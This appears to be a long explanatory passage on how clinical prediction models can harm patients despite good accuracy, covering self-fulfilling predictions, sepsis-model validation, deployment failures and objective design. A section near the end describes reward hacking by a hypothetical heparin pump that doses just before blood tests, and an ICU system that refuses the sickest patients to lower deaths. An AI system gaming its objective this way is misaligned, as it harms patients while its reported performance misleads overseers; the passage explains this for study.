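Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a harmful model can still predict well. Their first result concerns discrimination, which is how well a model separates people who will have an outcome from people who won't, as measured by AUROC.

A hypothetical hospital treats two groups of 100 patients. With treatment, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survive, and a model fitted to the records predicts these rates exactly. The treatment is burdensome, so the hospital stops giving it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%. The first group is still treated and its survival rate stays the same, but without treatment the second group's survival rate falls to 20%.

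| | Everyone treated | Only the first group treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in the first group | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors in the second group | 40 | 20 |
| All survivors | 100 | 80 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one survivor and one patient who died, that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. Before the change there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. The model ranks 3,600 of them correctly, because the survivor is in the first group and the other patient is in the second. Another 4,800 are tied, because both patients are in the same group and have the same prediction. The AUROC is therefore (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000 = 0.60. After the change there are 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs, of which 4,800 are correct and 4,000 are tied, so the AUROC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or about 0.71.

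Twenty more people have died, yet the model looks better because withholding treatment widened the gap between the groups. The average squared error also improves, from 0.24 to 0.22, and under the formula above all of that improvement is steering.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a more realistic hypothetical case. Because palliative radiotherapy has side effects, a cancer centre gives it only to the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model uses tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they don't get the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiation. The centre ends up treating the wrong patients, yet the model's discrimination, its ability to separate patients who die sooner from those who live longer, improves. Doctors use some real scores this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to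 spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that would probably be futile.

The proof needs some strong assumptions. Before deployment, the hospital treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats only the patients whose prediction is above a threshold, and some patients fall on each side. The model uses a single yes-or-no feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment helps both groups (with some survivors and some deaths in each), the AUROC cannot fall after deployment. The model is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that was benefiting, or gives treatment to a group that the treatment hurts. These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on the old records, so good validation does not rule out harm.

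Under the same assumptions, somebody who knows the old policy can work out what a change in AUROC means:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
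| Patients at high predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row resembles an alarm that prompts a new preventive treatment for the sickest patients. If the treatment works, their outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUROC goes down. A hospital that judged the alarm by its AUROC might switch it off even though it was helping patients. The invented hospital could make the same mistake. If the treatment had been harming the second group, and stopping it had raised their survival to 60%, using the model would have saved 20 people but its AUROC would have dropped to 0.50.

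Few real hospitals treat everyone or no one, and real models have many inputs. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work, and they used only simulated data. In their simulations, the AUROC of some harmful models rises by more than 0.1 even without extreme treatment effects. They recommend the table only for judging a model after it has been deployed without proper testing. Even so, the proof discredits the common inference that a model with good discrimination is safe to use, which much guidance about routine monitoring still relies on.

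### When the predictions stay accurate

A model is calibrated if, among patients it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated after a hospital starts acting on its predictions, using it has not changed the outcome it predicts.

If a model is calibrated on the old records, its prediction for each group equals that group's survival under the old policy. If it is also calibrated after deployment, the same prediction equals survival under the new policy. Survival in each group is therefore unchanged, so either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference to survival. The assumptions are again a yes-or-no feature, an old policy of treating everyone or no one, and a new policy that treats some patients and not others according to a threshold.

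Van Amsterdam and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a model that stays perfectly calibrated after doctors start using it is not useful for treatment decisions, because their theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. If radiotherapy did not prolong some patients' lives, a model that led doctors to stop giving it to them would remain perfectly calibrated for survival, and those patients would be spared the side effects.

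Checking calibration does reveal the invented hospital's mistake. The model predicted 40% survival for the second group and 20% survived, which is a sign of harm as long as nothing else changed. But researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, and they usually respond to a badly calibrated model by refitting it. The refitted model would predict 20% survival, the hospital would keep withholding treatment, and 20% of the group would still survive, so the model would appear well calibrated in every later check.

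Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model like this performatively stable, meaning that no other model does better on the data that result from using it. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the new data give no reason to change them. Repeatedly retraining a model tends to produce a stable one if the data don't change too much when the model does. This is a reason to distrust the advice to keep clinical models accurate by updating them often, since the updates can make a harmful policy permanent.

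For the second group, 20% is the only prediction that can come true. If the model predicts 50% or less, the hospital withholds treatment and 20% survive. If it predicts more, the hospital treats them and 40% survive. A false prediction of 55% would save 20 lives. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy "a paradoxical notion" in this setting.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, makes the point in general. He proves that it is always possible to find predictions that are calibrated after deployment, however people respond to them, and to do so efficiently. He also shows that such predictions can match the outcomes exactly while explaining none of the variation between people. (This doesn't conflict with the theorem of van Amsterdam and colleagues, which requires calibration before deployment as well.)

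### Loops in intensive care

These effects are likely in intensive care because doctors there act on predictions within hours and the treatments can determine whether a patient survives. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of each kind.

The self-fulfilling one involves ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and often causes complications, so a hospital might reasonably refuse it to anyone whose chance of survival is below 10%. In their illustration, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, doctors follow the model and such patients die without ECMO. The hospital then retrains the model on the new records, and from 2025 it predicts 0%. ECMO may have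 improved enough by then to save some of these patients, but the hospital cannot find out because none of them receive it.

In the self-defeating loop, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the warning looks like a false alarm. The better the treatment works, the more the model seems to overestimate the risk, and clinicians may stop trusting it. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often staff follow the model's recommendations. If they nearly always do, a fall in accuracy may mean that the treatment is working.

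Both loops are illustrations, with dates and percentages chosen to show the mechanism, and the pneumonia networks were never used in patient care. These cases show that the harm can happen and that the usual measures would miss it, but not how often it happens in hospitals that use such models now. That is difficult to find out because those measures would miss the harm there too.

### Predicting the result of each treatment

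A single survival estimate combines people who had different care. Suppose the 9% in the ECMO case came from 100 past patients. Twenty had received ECMO and five of them survived, while four of the other 80 survived without it. The overall survival rate is below the hospital's limit, even though 25% of the patients who received ECMO survived.

Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both recommend prediction under intervention, estimating a patient's outcome separately for each treatment they might get. The Transplant Benefit Score already works this way. In the ECMO example, the estimates would be 25% with the treatment and 5% without it, and the case for refusing it would look much weaker.

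It might also be misleading, because doctors may have given ECMO to the 20 strongest patients, who would have done better anyway. Statisticians can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but they must assume that the records include every important difference. They don't need that assumption if they have data from a suitable randomised trial.

The method also needs data on patients who received each treatment, which the worst cases in this section lack. The invented hospital had treated everybody, so its records contained no information about survival without treatment, and no analysis of them could have predicted the fall to 20%. The pneumonia records probably included very few asthma patients whom doctors had sent home. Caruana and colleagues point out that varying patients' care just to fill such gaps is usually unethical.

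A more accurate prediction does not determine what a hospital should do with it. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) used simulations based on a breast cancer dataset to test a model that took its own prediction into account when estimating the outcome. This greatly improved accuracy in some conditions, but the researchers could make the same model pursue a different outcome by changing only the decision rule. Somebody has to choose that rule on grounds other than accuracy.

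### Trials and discounted records

The most direct test is to randomise the deployment. In a cluster-randomised trial, some wards or hospitals get the model and others don't, and researchers compare what happens to the patients. They don't need a theory of how doctors respond to the model, because the patients' outcomes already include the effect of that response. In the invented hospital, survival would be 40% with the model and 50% without it, whatever the AUROC.

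Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients, the treatments and the model may all have changed. They can also miss harm to a small group. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients have asthma and that a model raises the death rate in this group from 5% to 15%. The death rate among all pneumonia patients would rise only from about 11% to about 11.5%. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 60,000 patients in each arm to have a good chance of detecting this, and more if it randomised whole hospitals. Researchers could look at asthma patients separately, but only if they already suspected a problem there. Reading the model before the trial, as the pneumonia team did with its rules, is a much cheaper way to find reasons for suspicion, and it also protects the patients in the trial.

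In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy that is easier to carry out. They consider AI systems that help doctors judge whether further treatment is futile, and suggest that such a system should give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced when it learns from new cases. They have not tested the idea, and they accept that it leaves less data to learn from.

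Suppose the invented hospital refits its model on 100 old patients from the second group, 40 of whom survived, and 100 new ones, 20 of whom survived. If each new patient has weight *w*, the predicted survival is (40 + 20*w*) / (1 + *w*) per cent. The prediction falls to 30% at full weight (*w* = 1) and stays at 40% at zero weight (*w* = 0). The discount therefore stops the spiral, but 40% is still below the hospital's threshold, so the second group still goes without treatment. In the ECMO case, the discount would keep the prediction at 9%, also below the limit, and would hide any recent improvement in the technology.

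It would not have helped with asthma either, because doctors produced that pattern before any model existed. Prince and colleagues similarly concede that, with the discount, AI might be only as problematic as doctors' own self-fulfilling predictions. They also suggest looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction. These are the most informative new records a hospital could have, since they show what the treatment does for people who would have gone untreated if doctors had followed the model. But doctors who override a score probably pick patients who look stronger than the score suggests, so even these records would make the treatment seem better than it is.

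## Why do systems that test well fail in a real clinic?

Suppose a second hospital buys the hypothetical readmission score. The target is close to what the hospital wants, and the score did well on the first hospital's records, but the results are still disappointing. The new hospital's patients may be older or poorer than the people whose records trained the model. The list of patients to call may arrive at six in the evening, after the nurses who make the calls have gone home. Or the calls may have worked at the first hospital because a ward clerk corrected the phone numbers every morning, a task that wasn't in anyone's instructions.

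The difference in patients is called distribution shift. The late list is an output that nobody can act on, and the clerk's corrections are an unwritten work practice. Any of these can make an accurate model fail in the clinic, but only distribution shift is likely to show up when a hospital checks the model's accuracy, so the other two are easy to overlook.

### The same model in different hospitals

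Doctors who find themselves in an unfamiliar setting usually become more cautious. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, point out that a model often has no equivalent reaction, and gives confident predictions for patients unlike any in its training data. A change of equipment can be enough. One system for reading eye scans worked on images from one machine but not from another, until its developers added a step to standardise them. The passage of time can do it too: a model that predicted acute kidney injury raised more false alarms as the condition became rarer. (Some models do travel well. A sepsis model trained in intensive care also worked in a community hospital.)

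The Epic Sepsis Model has had more outside testing than most such models. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and still set off frequent false alarms. The introduction to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside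 tests.

Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis, rather than from distribution shift. Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers conceded that the company's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little use to a hospital or its patients. The Michigan team also excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The model used antibiotics as an input, so without this exclusion it could do well partly by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected an infection.

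Epic's second version, from 2022, uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems that had all retrained it. The old version, which ran silently in the background on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version's was higher at every site. For the comparison below, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the new model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it had a chance to predict.

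| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases too early for a usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A score threshold tuned at one hospital can work poorly at another. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

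These figures might overstate the model's accuracy. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders, so some of the predictions may have been self-fulfilling. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They trained the same software on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals and tested it on 198,494 later ones. The AUROC was 0.89, well within the range of the four other systems, so alerts probably did not inflate the other systems' results by much.

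The AUROC of 0.89 applies to the definition of sepsis that researchers mostly use, which counted 5,832 of the visits as cases. The definition behind US hospital quality reporting gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94, and the one for public health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85. The patients and the model's scores were the same each time, so a hospital must choose a definition of sepsis before it can measure how accurate its model is.

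### What can anyone do with the output?

In the 2026 study, about 41 of every 1,000 visits to the Michigan hospital would count as sepsis. The model would flag 25 of them, along with about 163 patients who did not have sepsis. The alerts can also repeat, because the model recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeats for eight hours made the alerts much less frequent but did not fix their low accuracy. They suggest that nurses check flagged patients at the bedside, or that teams discuss them together, but both take staff time. The study was not designed to find out whether fewer patients died.

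The last row of the table reflects differences in how fast hospitals draw and process blood. In a patient's first hour, the model needs a complete blood count to give a reliable score. At Michigan, 30.1% of the sepsis patients met the criteria in that first hour with no blood count available, and the researchers left them out when they set the threshold. With those patients included, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases. More laboratory staff might raise that figure more cheaply than a better model would.

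Google's eye-screening system had problems in clinics that had little to do with how well it read photographs. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only about 200 retina specialists. In the existing screening programme, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to an ophthalmologist. The new system was supposed to grade the images on the spot. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics to study the system in use.

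Nurses often took the photographs in poor light, and the system did not grade images below its quality threshold. A patient whose image was rejected could have to travel to see a specialist, even if nothing was wrong. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* also lists slow internet connections among the problems. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

The designers had a good reason for the threshold, since a guess based on a dark photograph could miss disease. Challen and colleagues also recommend that a system refuse to make a prediction when it has too little information. But the effect of a refusal depends on where the patient is. It delays the patient by ten minutes if a specialist works down the corridor, but in a rural clinic it may cost the patient a day's wages.

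*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later trial at nine Thai sites, reported an accuracy of 94.7% for disease that threatens sight. The system referred 2,412 of the 7,651 patients, some because their eyes were damaged and others because their images could not be graded. The trial confirms that the model could read photographs from real clinics, but its accuracy figure doesn't measure how many of the referred patients reached a specialist.

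Clinicians can also act on an output too readily. Automation complacency is the tendency to stop checking a system that is usually right. According to Challen and colleagues, people are least likely to catch its mistakes when it has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks and their shift is nearly over. In the closely related automation bias, a clinician accepts the system's answer and stops looking for other evidence. This effect is reportedly strongest when the answer is that the patient is normal. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a review of research from 2025. In several of the reviewed studies, clinicians followed incorrect advice despite detectable errors, and made worse decisions than they would have made without AI.

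Distribution shift is more dangerous when doctors have become complacent. When a model that has been right for months is used on an unfamiliar kind of patient, it can give a confident wrong answer to a doctor who no longer checks. Unless the software can detect unfamiliar cases, the screen looks the same as it does when the answer is right. Better average accuracy may even increase the risk, because it gives doctors more reason to stop checking.

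Hospitals therefore learn little from how often clinicians follow a system's advice. A rate of 95% could mean that the advice is excellent or that nobody is reading it critically. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who focus on trust, reliance and accuracy miss both how AI fails to help patients and how clinicians use it successfully. It is a position paper, not an experiment, but the sepsis and eye-screening cases both support its argument.

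### Keeping the model and changing the goal

Some tools are unlikely to help in a clinic because their developers found that the available records could not support the original goal, so they kept the records and changed the goal. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) looked for this in papers published between January 2023 and June 2024 about decision-support models that read the free text in health records. Of the 54 papers they found, ten described the development of a suitable model. For each of the ten, they compared what the model predicted with what it would have to predict to serve the clinical goal in the paper's introduction, and found a mismatch in three.

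| Clinical goal | What the model learned to predict | How the paper summed up the model |
|---|---|---|
| Give each patient with low back pain the best treatment | The treatment to which patients had been referred | Suggests "optimal treatments" |
| Find depression that goes unnoticed during cancer treatment | Depression that somebody had diagnosed | Identifies patients at risk of depression |
| Sort ear, nose and throat referrals by a hospital's official criteria | Past categories, which did not always follow the criteria | Automates sorting based on the criteria |

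The depression model shows the damage most clearly. It was built because cancer clinicians overlook depression, but the patients they overlooked were recorded as not depressed. The more closely the model matched the records, the more of those patients it would miss, and the higher its measured accuracy would be.

The developers of all three models knew about the mismatch and discussed it in their papers. They carried on because they could still reach other goals. Two of the teams had wanted to make decisions both better and faster, and the records they had could still help with speed. The back pain team wanted to know whether adding text from referral letters improved the predictions. It could measure this with any target, as long as the versions with and without the text used the same one. Kernahan and colleagues accept that such results are worth publishing, but they object that the original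 problem was quietly dropped and that a hospital manager who read only the summaries would not notice. They want developers to decide before they start what finding would make them stop.

The researchers acknowledge that ten papers are far too few to show how common this is. They did not study any of the tools in use in a hospital, and they judged the models from published descriptions, without full access to the data. Still, the cost program and the liver score in earlier sections were developed in a similar way, to predict something for which records already existed. The new finding is that developers can recognise the problem, write about it and still build the model.

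### Work that nobody wrote down

Sepsis Watch is a deep-learning system that estimates which patients at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina are developing sepsis. Nurses from the rapid response team, who normally go to patients whose condition suddenly worsens, were to watch its scores and phone the doctor in charge of anyone at high risk.

*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) reports that the plan didn't account for a nurse having to call a doctor about the doctor's own patient, often without having seen the patient. This went against the usual hierarchy, and some doctors were indifferent or suspicious. In the magazine article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the nurse Dina Sarro says that when doctors asked why the system had picked out a patient, she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm".

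The nurses worked out their own solutions. They learned the doctors' schedules and called when a doctor was likely to be receptive, and they sometimes saved up several patients for one call to avoid seeming like a constant interruption. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work". HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* notes that it was tiring and sometimes upsetting. The hospital's description of the system did not mention this work.

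Sepsis Watch stayed in use, in large part because of these nurses. Another hospital that installed the same software would not also get the nurses' working habits, so it could have much worse results from identical predictions. In a comparison of Duke's patients before and after the launch, any improvement due to the nurses would also be counted as an effect of the software. Elish and Watkins studied one health system through interviews and observation, so they could not measure how much the nurses contributed.

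More capable software does not remove the need for such work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a general language model that reviewed doctors' decisions in Kenyan clinics. Clinicians who had it made fewer errors, but the clinics' staff had to work actively to get them to use it. (The study found no significant difference in how patients said they were doing, although only 40% of patients responded.)

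In the sepsis and eye-screening cases, everyone agreed on what a correct prediction would be. Bhardwaj and Faraj (2025), in *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained*, doubt that this holds for hospital scheduling. They studied a Canadian hospital as it developed an AI system to schedule operations, attending 23 design meetings, shadowing the booking clerks for 82 hours, holding 56 interviews and reading 478 pages of design documents. The system was meant to predict how long each operation would take, flag likely overruns and rank patients by priority, so that operating rooms stood empty less often.

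Surgeons and the project's sponsors told the developers what scheduling involved, but the clerks and nurses who did it had no part in the project. "They just fill the slots," one surgeon said of the clerks. The researchers saw clerks judge from notes and recent cancellations whether a patient was really ready for surgery. The clerks also knew which surgeons overran, and they treated a cancellation as more serious if the patient had travelled a long way or arranged childcare. When an emergency took over an operating room, they renegotiated the rest of the day's schedule.

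The system's designers knew that emergencies displaced planned operations, so they added a rule that gave priority to patients whose operations had been cancelled before. But the rule counted only cancellations on the day of surgery. One man chartered a plane to get to the hospital, had his operation cancelled and got no priority.

The data on how long operations took were also unreliable. Some surgeons entered the code for a shorter procedure, which got them the equipment they wanted and a smaller slot that was easier to book. A clerk described one surgeon who always put down 2.5 hours and always needed at least 3.5. Only some specialties included anaesthesia time in the recorded length.

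Administrators wanted to put the patients who had waited longest first, but a nurse manager asked whether someone who had waited almost a year should really go ahead of someone with cancer. The clerks had been settling such conflicts case by case, and most people at the hospital did not realise that the rules conflicted until the developers asked for a single ranking.

Bhardwaj and Faraj conclude that there may be no dominant "ground truth", meaning no single correct schedule for a system to learn. That seems right for the order of patients, but it goes too far for the rest. An operation has a real length even if the records are wrong, and the cancellation rule had a clear purpose that a programmer could capture by counting earlier cancellations.

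They also call the clerks' negotiations just, but they didn't measure who got an operation and when. Discretion can help the patient who phones most often as well as the man with the chartered plane, so the surgeons had reason to ask for consistency. The system was still in development, so nobody knows whether it would have served patients worse than the clerks did.

### Would more local data solve the problem?

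One might reply that the models only lacked information about the place where they were used, and that the failures should disappear if a hospital trained the model on enough of its own records.

The Epic model is the best evidence for this reply. Its second version learned from each hospital's own patients and did better at every site. But Epic also changed the type of model and dealt with the problems in the original's inputs and definition. Since all four health systems retrained it, Wong and colleagues could not tell how it would have done without local data. Local data still very plausibly helped, because they address distribution shift. A hospital can use them to adapt a model to a different scanner or an older population, and to decide where to set its threshold. The data have to be kept up to date, though. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in accuracy, but their study lasted less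 than six months.

Local data do much less to reduce false alarms. Dutta and colleagues had a quarter of a million local visits to learn from, but at a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases, only 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis. Because only about 3% of visits involved sepsis, false alarms outnumbered true ones, as they did with the readmission score.

More records of the same kind would not fix the depression model either, because they would contain more missed diagnoses. It needs different data, such as the results of screening every cancer patient for depression, and the back pain model needs data on whether patients got better. Collecting these data takes time and money, so the developers used what they had. The scheduling system could learn how long operations actually take if staff recorded when each patient entered and left the room.

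In Thailand, training the system on dim photographs or adding a lamp might have let it accept more photographs, but patients who needed a specialist would still have been just as far from one.

Duke's own clinicians, statisticians and engineers built Sepsis Watch for their own hospital, but the nurses still had to make it work. Duke could record when doctors respond well to calls and have the software time the alerts accordingly. But Duke could not use those records to determine how long a sepsis warning may be delayed until a doctor is receptive, and would have to decide that itself.

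The same is true of the patient with cancer and the patient who has waited almost a year. A model trained on the clerks' past decisions would learn some average of their compromises, including the ones the hospital regrets. The hospital could instead choose a rule and have the software follow it, but the administrators and the nurse manager would first have to agree on one.

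## Can the role be written into the objective?

Even if the administrators and the nurse manager agree on who should go first, somebody still has to turn their agreement into a formula. The simplest way to put more of a system's role into its objective is to penalise mistakes more heavily when they do more harm. The most ambitious is to build a system that treats its written objective as evidence of what the designers meant. Both methods supply built-in context.

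In 2016 Dario Amodei and other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of ways in which learning systems could cause accidental harm. Challen and colleagues applied the list to medicine and added problems of their own. Five of the problems on their list concern the design of an objective.

| Problem | Clinical example |
|---|---|
| Insensitivity to impact | A classifier gains accuracy on harmless moles and misses some skin cancers |
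| Side effects | A ventilator keeps oxygen levels up today and damages the lungs |
| Reward hacking | A drug pump produces good blood tests without good control |
| Unsafe exploration | A drug pump tries dangerously large doses to see if they work faster |
| Unscalable oversight | An insulin pump needs the patient to report everything they eat |

The first problem had already appeared in tests of skin classifiers. In 2019 the researchers called the other four "merely theoretical in medicine", because these mainly affect systems that act and keep learning on their own. The researchers illustrated these four with a hypothetical pump for the drug heparin, based on real research.

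### Good blood tests and bad control

Heparin slows blood clotting. Too much can cause bleeding, and too little lets clots form. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Heparin Dosing* (2023) warns that wrong doses are risky because the drug acts fast. Staff check its effect with a blood test called the aPTT, which measures clotting time in seconds. The target range at one Boston hospital is 60 to 100 seconds, according to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021).

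Several research groups have tried to improve the dosing with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises a numerical reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019) describes a 2016 study that used records from 4,470 intensive care patients. The reward was 1 when a patient's aPTT was in range and fell quickly towards −1 as the result moved away from the range.

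The purpose is to keep the patient's blood in range all the time, but the laboratory measures it only now and then. Challen and colleagues suggest that a pump might stumble on the trick of giving a pulse of heparin just before each test. Suppose a hypothetical pump can change its flow at any moment, the laboratory tests the patient every six hours for two days, and the reward is the number of tests in range:

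R = Σₖ 1[60 ≤ aPTT(tₖ) ≤ 100], for k = 1 to 8

Here tₖ is the time of test *k*, and the bracket is 1 if the result is in range and 0 if it isn't. One policy keeps a fairly steady flow. Another gives a pulse before each test, which puts the patient in range for an hour and a half, then gives too little until the next pulse.

| | Steady flow | Pulse before each test |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in range (the reward) | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
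| Hours in range | 36 | 12 |
| Hours with too much heparin | 6 | 0 |
| Hours with too little heparin | 6 | 36 |

The pulses earn a perfect score and leave the patient at risk of clots for 36 hours out of 48. This is reward hacking: the policy scores well on the objective in a way that defeats its purpose. It requires no cunning, only a learning procedure that keeps whatever scores best. Ueda, Walston and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare*, give another hypothetical case, in which a system told to reduce deaths in intensive care refuses to admit the sickest patients. (A human manager with the same target could do that too.)

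As the survey describes it, the 2016 policy could not have used the pulse trick, because it chose a dose after each test and kept to it until the next one. This limit on its actions protected patients from a weakness in its reward, whether or not anyone intended this.

The evaluation would have been less help, because the researchers compared the policy with clinicians by the reward each accumulated. The policy came out ahead, but a pump that games its reward would also do well. As with the cost program, they would have needed a measure outside the objective, such as the number of clots and bleeds.

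### Charging more for the worse mistake

A model trained for accuracy treats every mistake alike, whereas dermatologists who are unsure about a pigmented mole lean towards calling it cancer. This lowers their measured accuracy but protects their patients. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a system that beat clinicians on a mixed set of skin conditions but missed more of the malignant ones.

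Designers can correct this by giving each kind of mistake its own cost. Let C_miss be the cost of missing a cancer and C_biopsy the cost of a needless biopsy. If the chance of cancer is *p*, leaving the mole alone costs *p* × C_miss on average, and taking a biopsy costs (1 − *p*) × C_biopsy. The biopsy is the better choice when

p > C_biopsy / (C_biopsy + C_miss)

With equal costs, the threshold is 50%. If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, it is 5%.

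Suppose a classifier correctly gives 100 moles a 20% chance of being cancer and another 900 a 1% chance, so there are 29 cancers. With a biopsy threshold of 50%, nobody has a biopsy and doctors miss all 29 cancers, but the classifier is 97.1% accurate. With a threshold of 5%, 100 people have a biopsy and doctors find 20 of the cancers, but accuracy falls to 91.1%. If a missed cancer is as bad as 19 needless biopsies, the lower threshold reduces the total harm from the equivalent of 551 needless biopsies to 251.

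The number 19 has to reflect the system's role, because the right ratio depends on who will use the output and what they will do next. Early results from a study of the Apple Watch's software for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, confirmed only 34% of a small number of alerts. About two false alarms for each real case might be acceptable in a clinic for people who have had a stroke, but among healthy young people who bought a watch, they could send many for tests they don't need. Some software already weights errors unequally in a rougher way. Challen mentions the diagnostic program Isabel, which has a "can't miss" category that moves dangerous illnesses up its list of suggestions.

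Setting different penalties for too much and too little heparin doesn't change which pump policy scores better, as long as the penalties apply to test results. Suppose one of the steady policy's two failed tests showed too much heparin, with penalty C_high, and the other showed too little, with penalty C_low. The steady policy's total penalty is C_high + C_low. The pulsing policy failed no tests, so its penalty is zero, and it scores better whatever penalties the designers choose.

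The penalties start to matter when they apply to each hour of too much or too little heparin. The steady policy then has a total penalty of 6 C_high + 6 C_low and the pulses have 36 C_low, so the steady flow is better unless an hour of too much heparin is more than five times as bad as an hour of too little. That probably isn't the case for most patients, but it might be for somebody who has just had brain surgery, and then neither policy looks good. To use these penalties, the hospital needs a way to measure or estimate clotting between tests, and someone to set the penalties for each kind of patient.

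### Who waits in the overbooked slot?

Some objectives combine several goals. Clinics that expect patients to miss appointments often overbook, which means giving two people the same slot. Scheduling software then looks for the timetable with the lowest value of

w₁W + w₂I + w₃O

where *W* is the patients' average waiting time, *I* is the time the doctor spends idle and *O* is overtime. The weights say how much each of them matters to the clinic.

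*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a small example in which five patients share four half-hour slots. Patients *a* and *b* usually turn up, while *c*, *d* and *e* often don't. The software puts *a* first, *d* and *e* together in the second slot, *c* in the third and *b* in the last. This is efficient because *d* and *e* are unlikely to both turn up.

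If *c*, *d* and *e* each have a 50% chance of coming and every appointment takes exactly half an hour, *d* and *e* each wait 7.5 minutes on average. When either comes, the other also comes half the time, and one of the two has to wait 30 minutes. Patient *c* waits 30 minutes if both *d* and *e* come, which also averages 7.5 minutes. Patient *b* waits only if all three come, for an average of 3.75 minutes, and *a* never waits.

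In the example, *c*, *d* and *e* are Black and the other two are not. Black patients in the United States miss more appointments on average, partly because of low income and poor transport. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) applied standard scheduling methods to data from a large specialty clinic and found that Black patients would wait about 30% longer than others. The predictions were accurate, and the objective did not include race. It gave every patient's waiting time equal weight, so the software could put nearly all the waiting on the same people without a penalty in the objective.

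The researchers changed the first term of the objective. In outline, it became

w₁ max(W_B, W_N) + w₂I + w₃O

where W_B and W_N are the average waits of Black and non-Black patients. The waiting term now falls only if the group that waits longer waits less, so the software gains nothing by moving delays from one group to the other. Shanklin and colleagues compare this "race-aware" objective with three other remedies.

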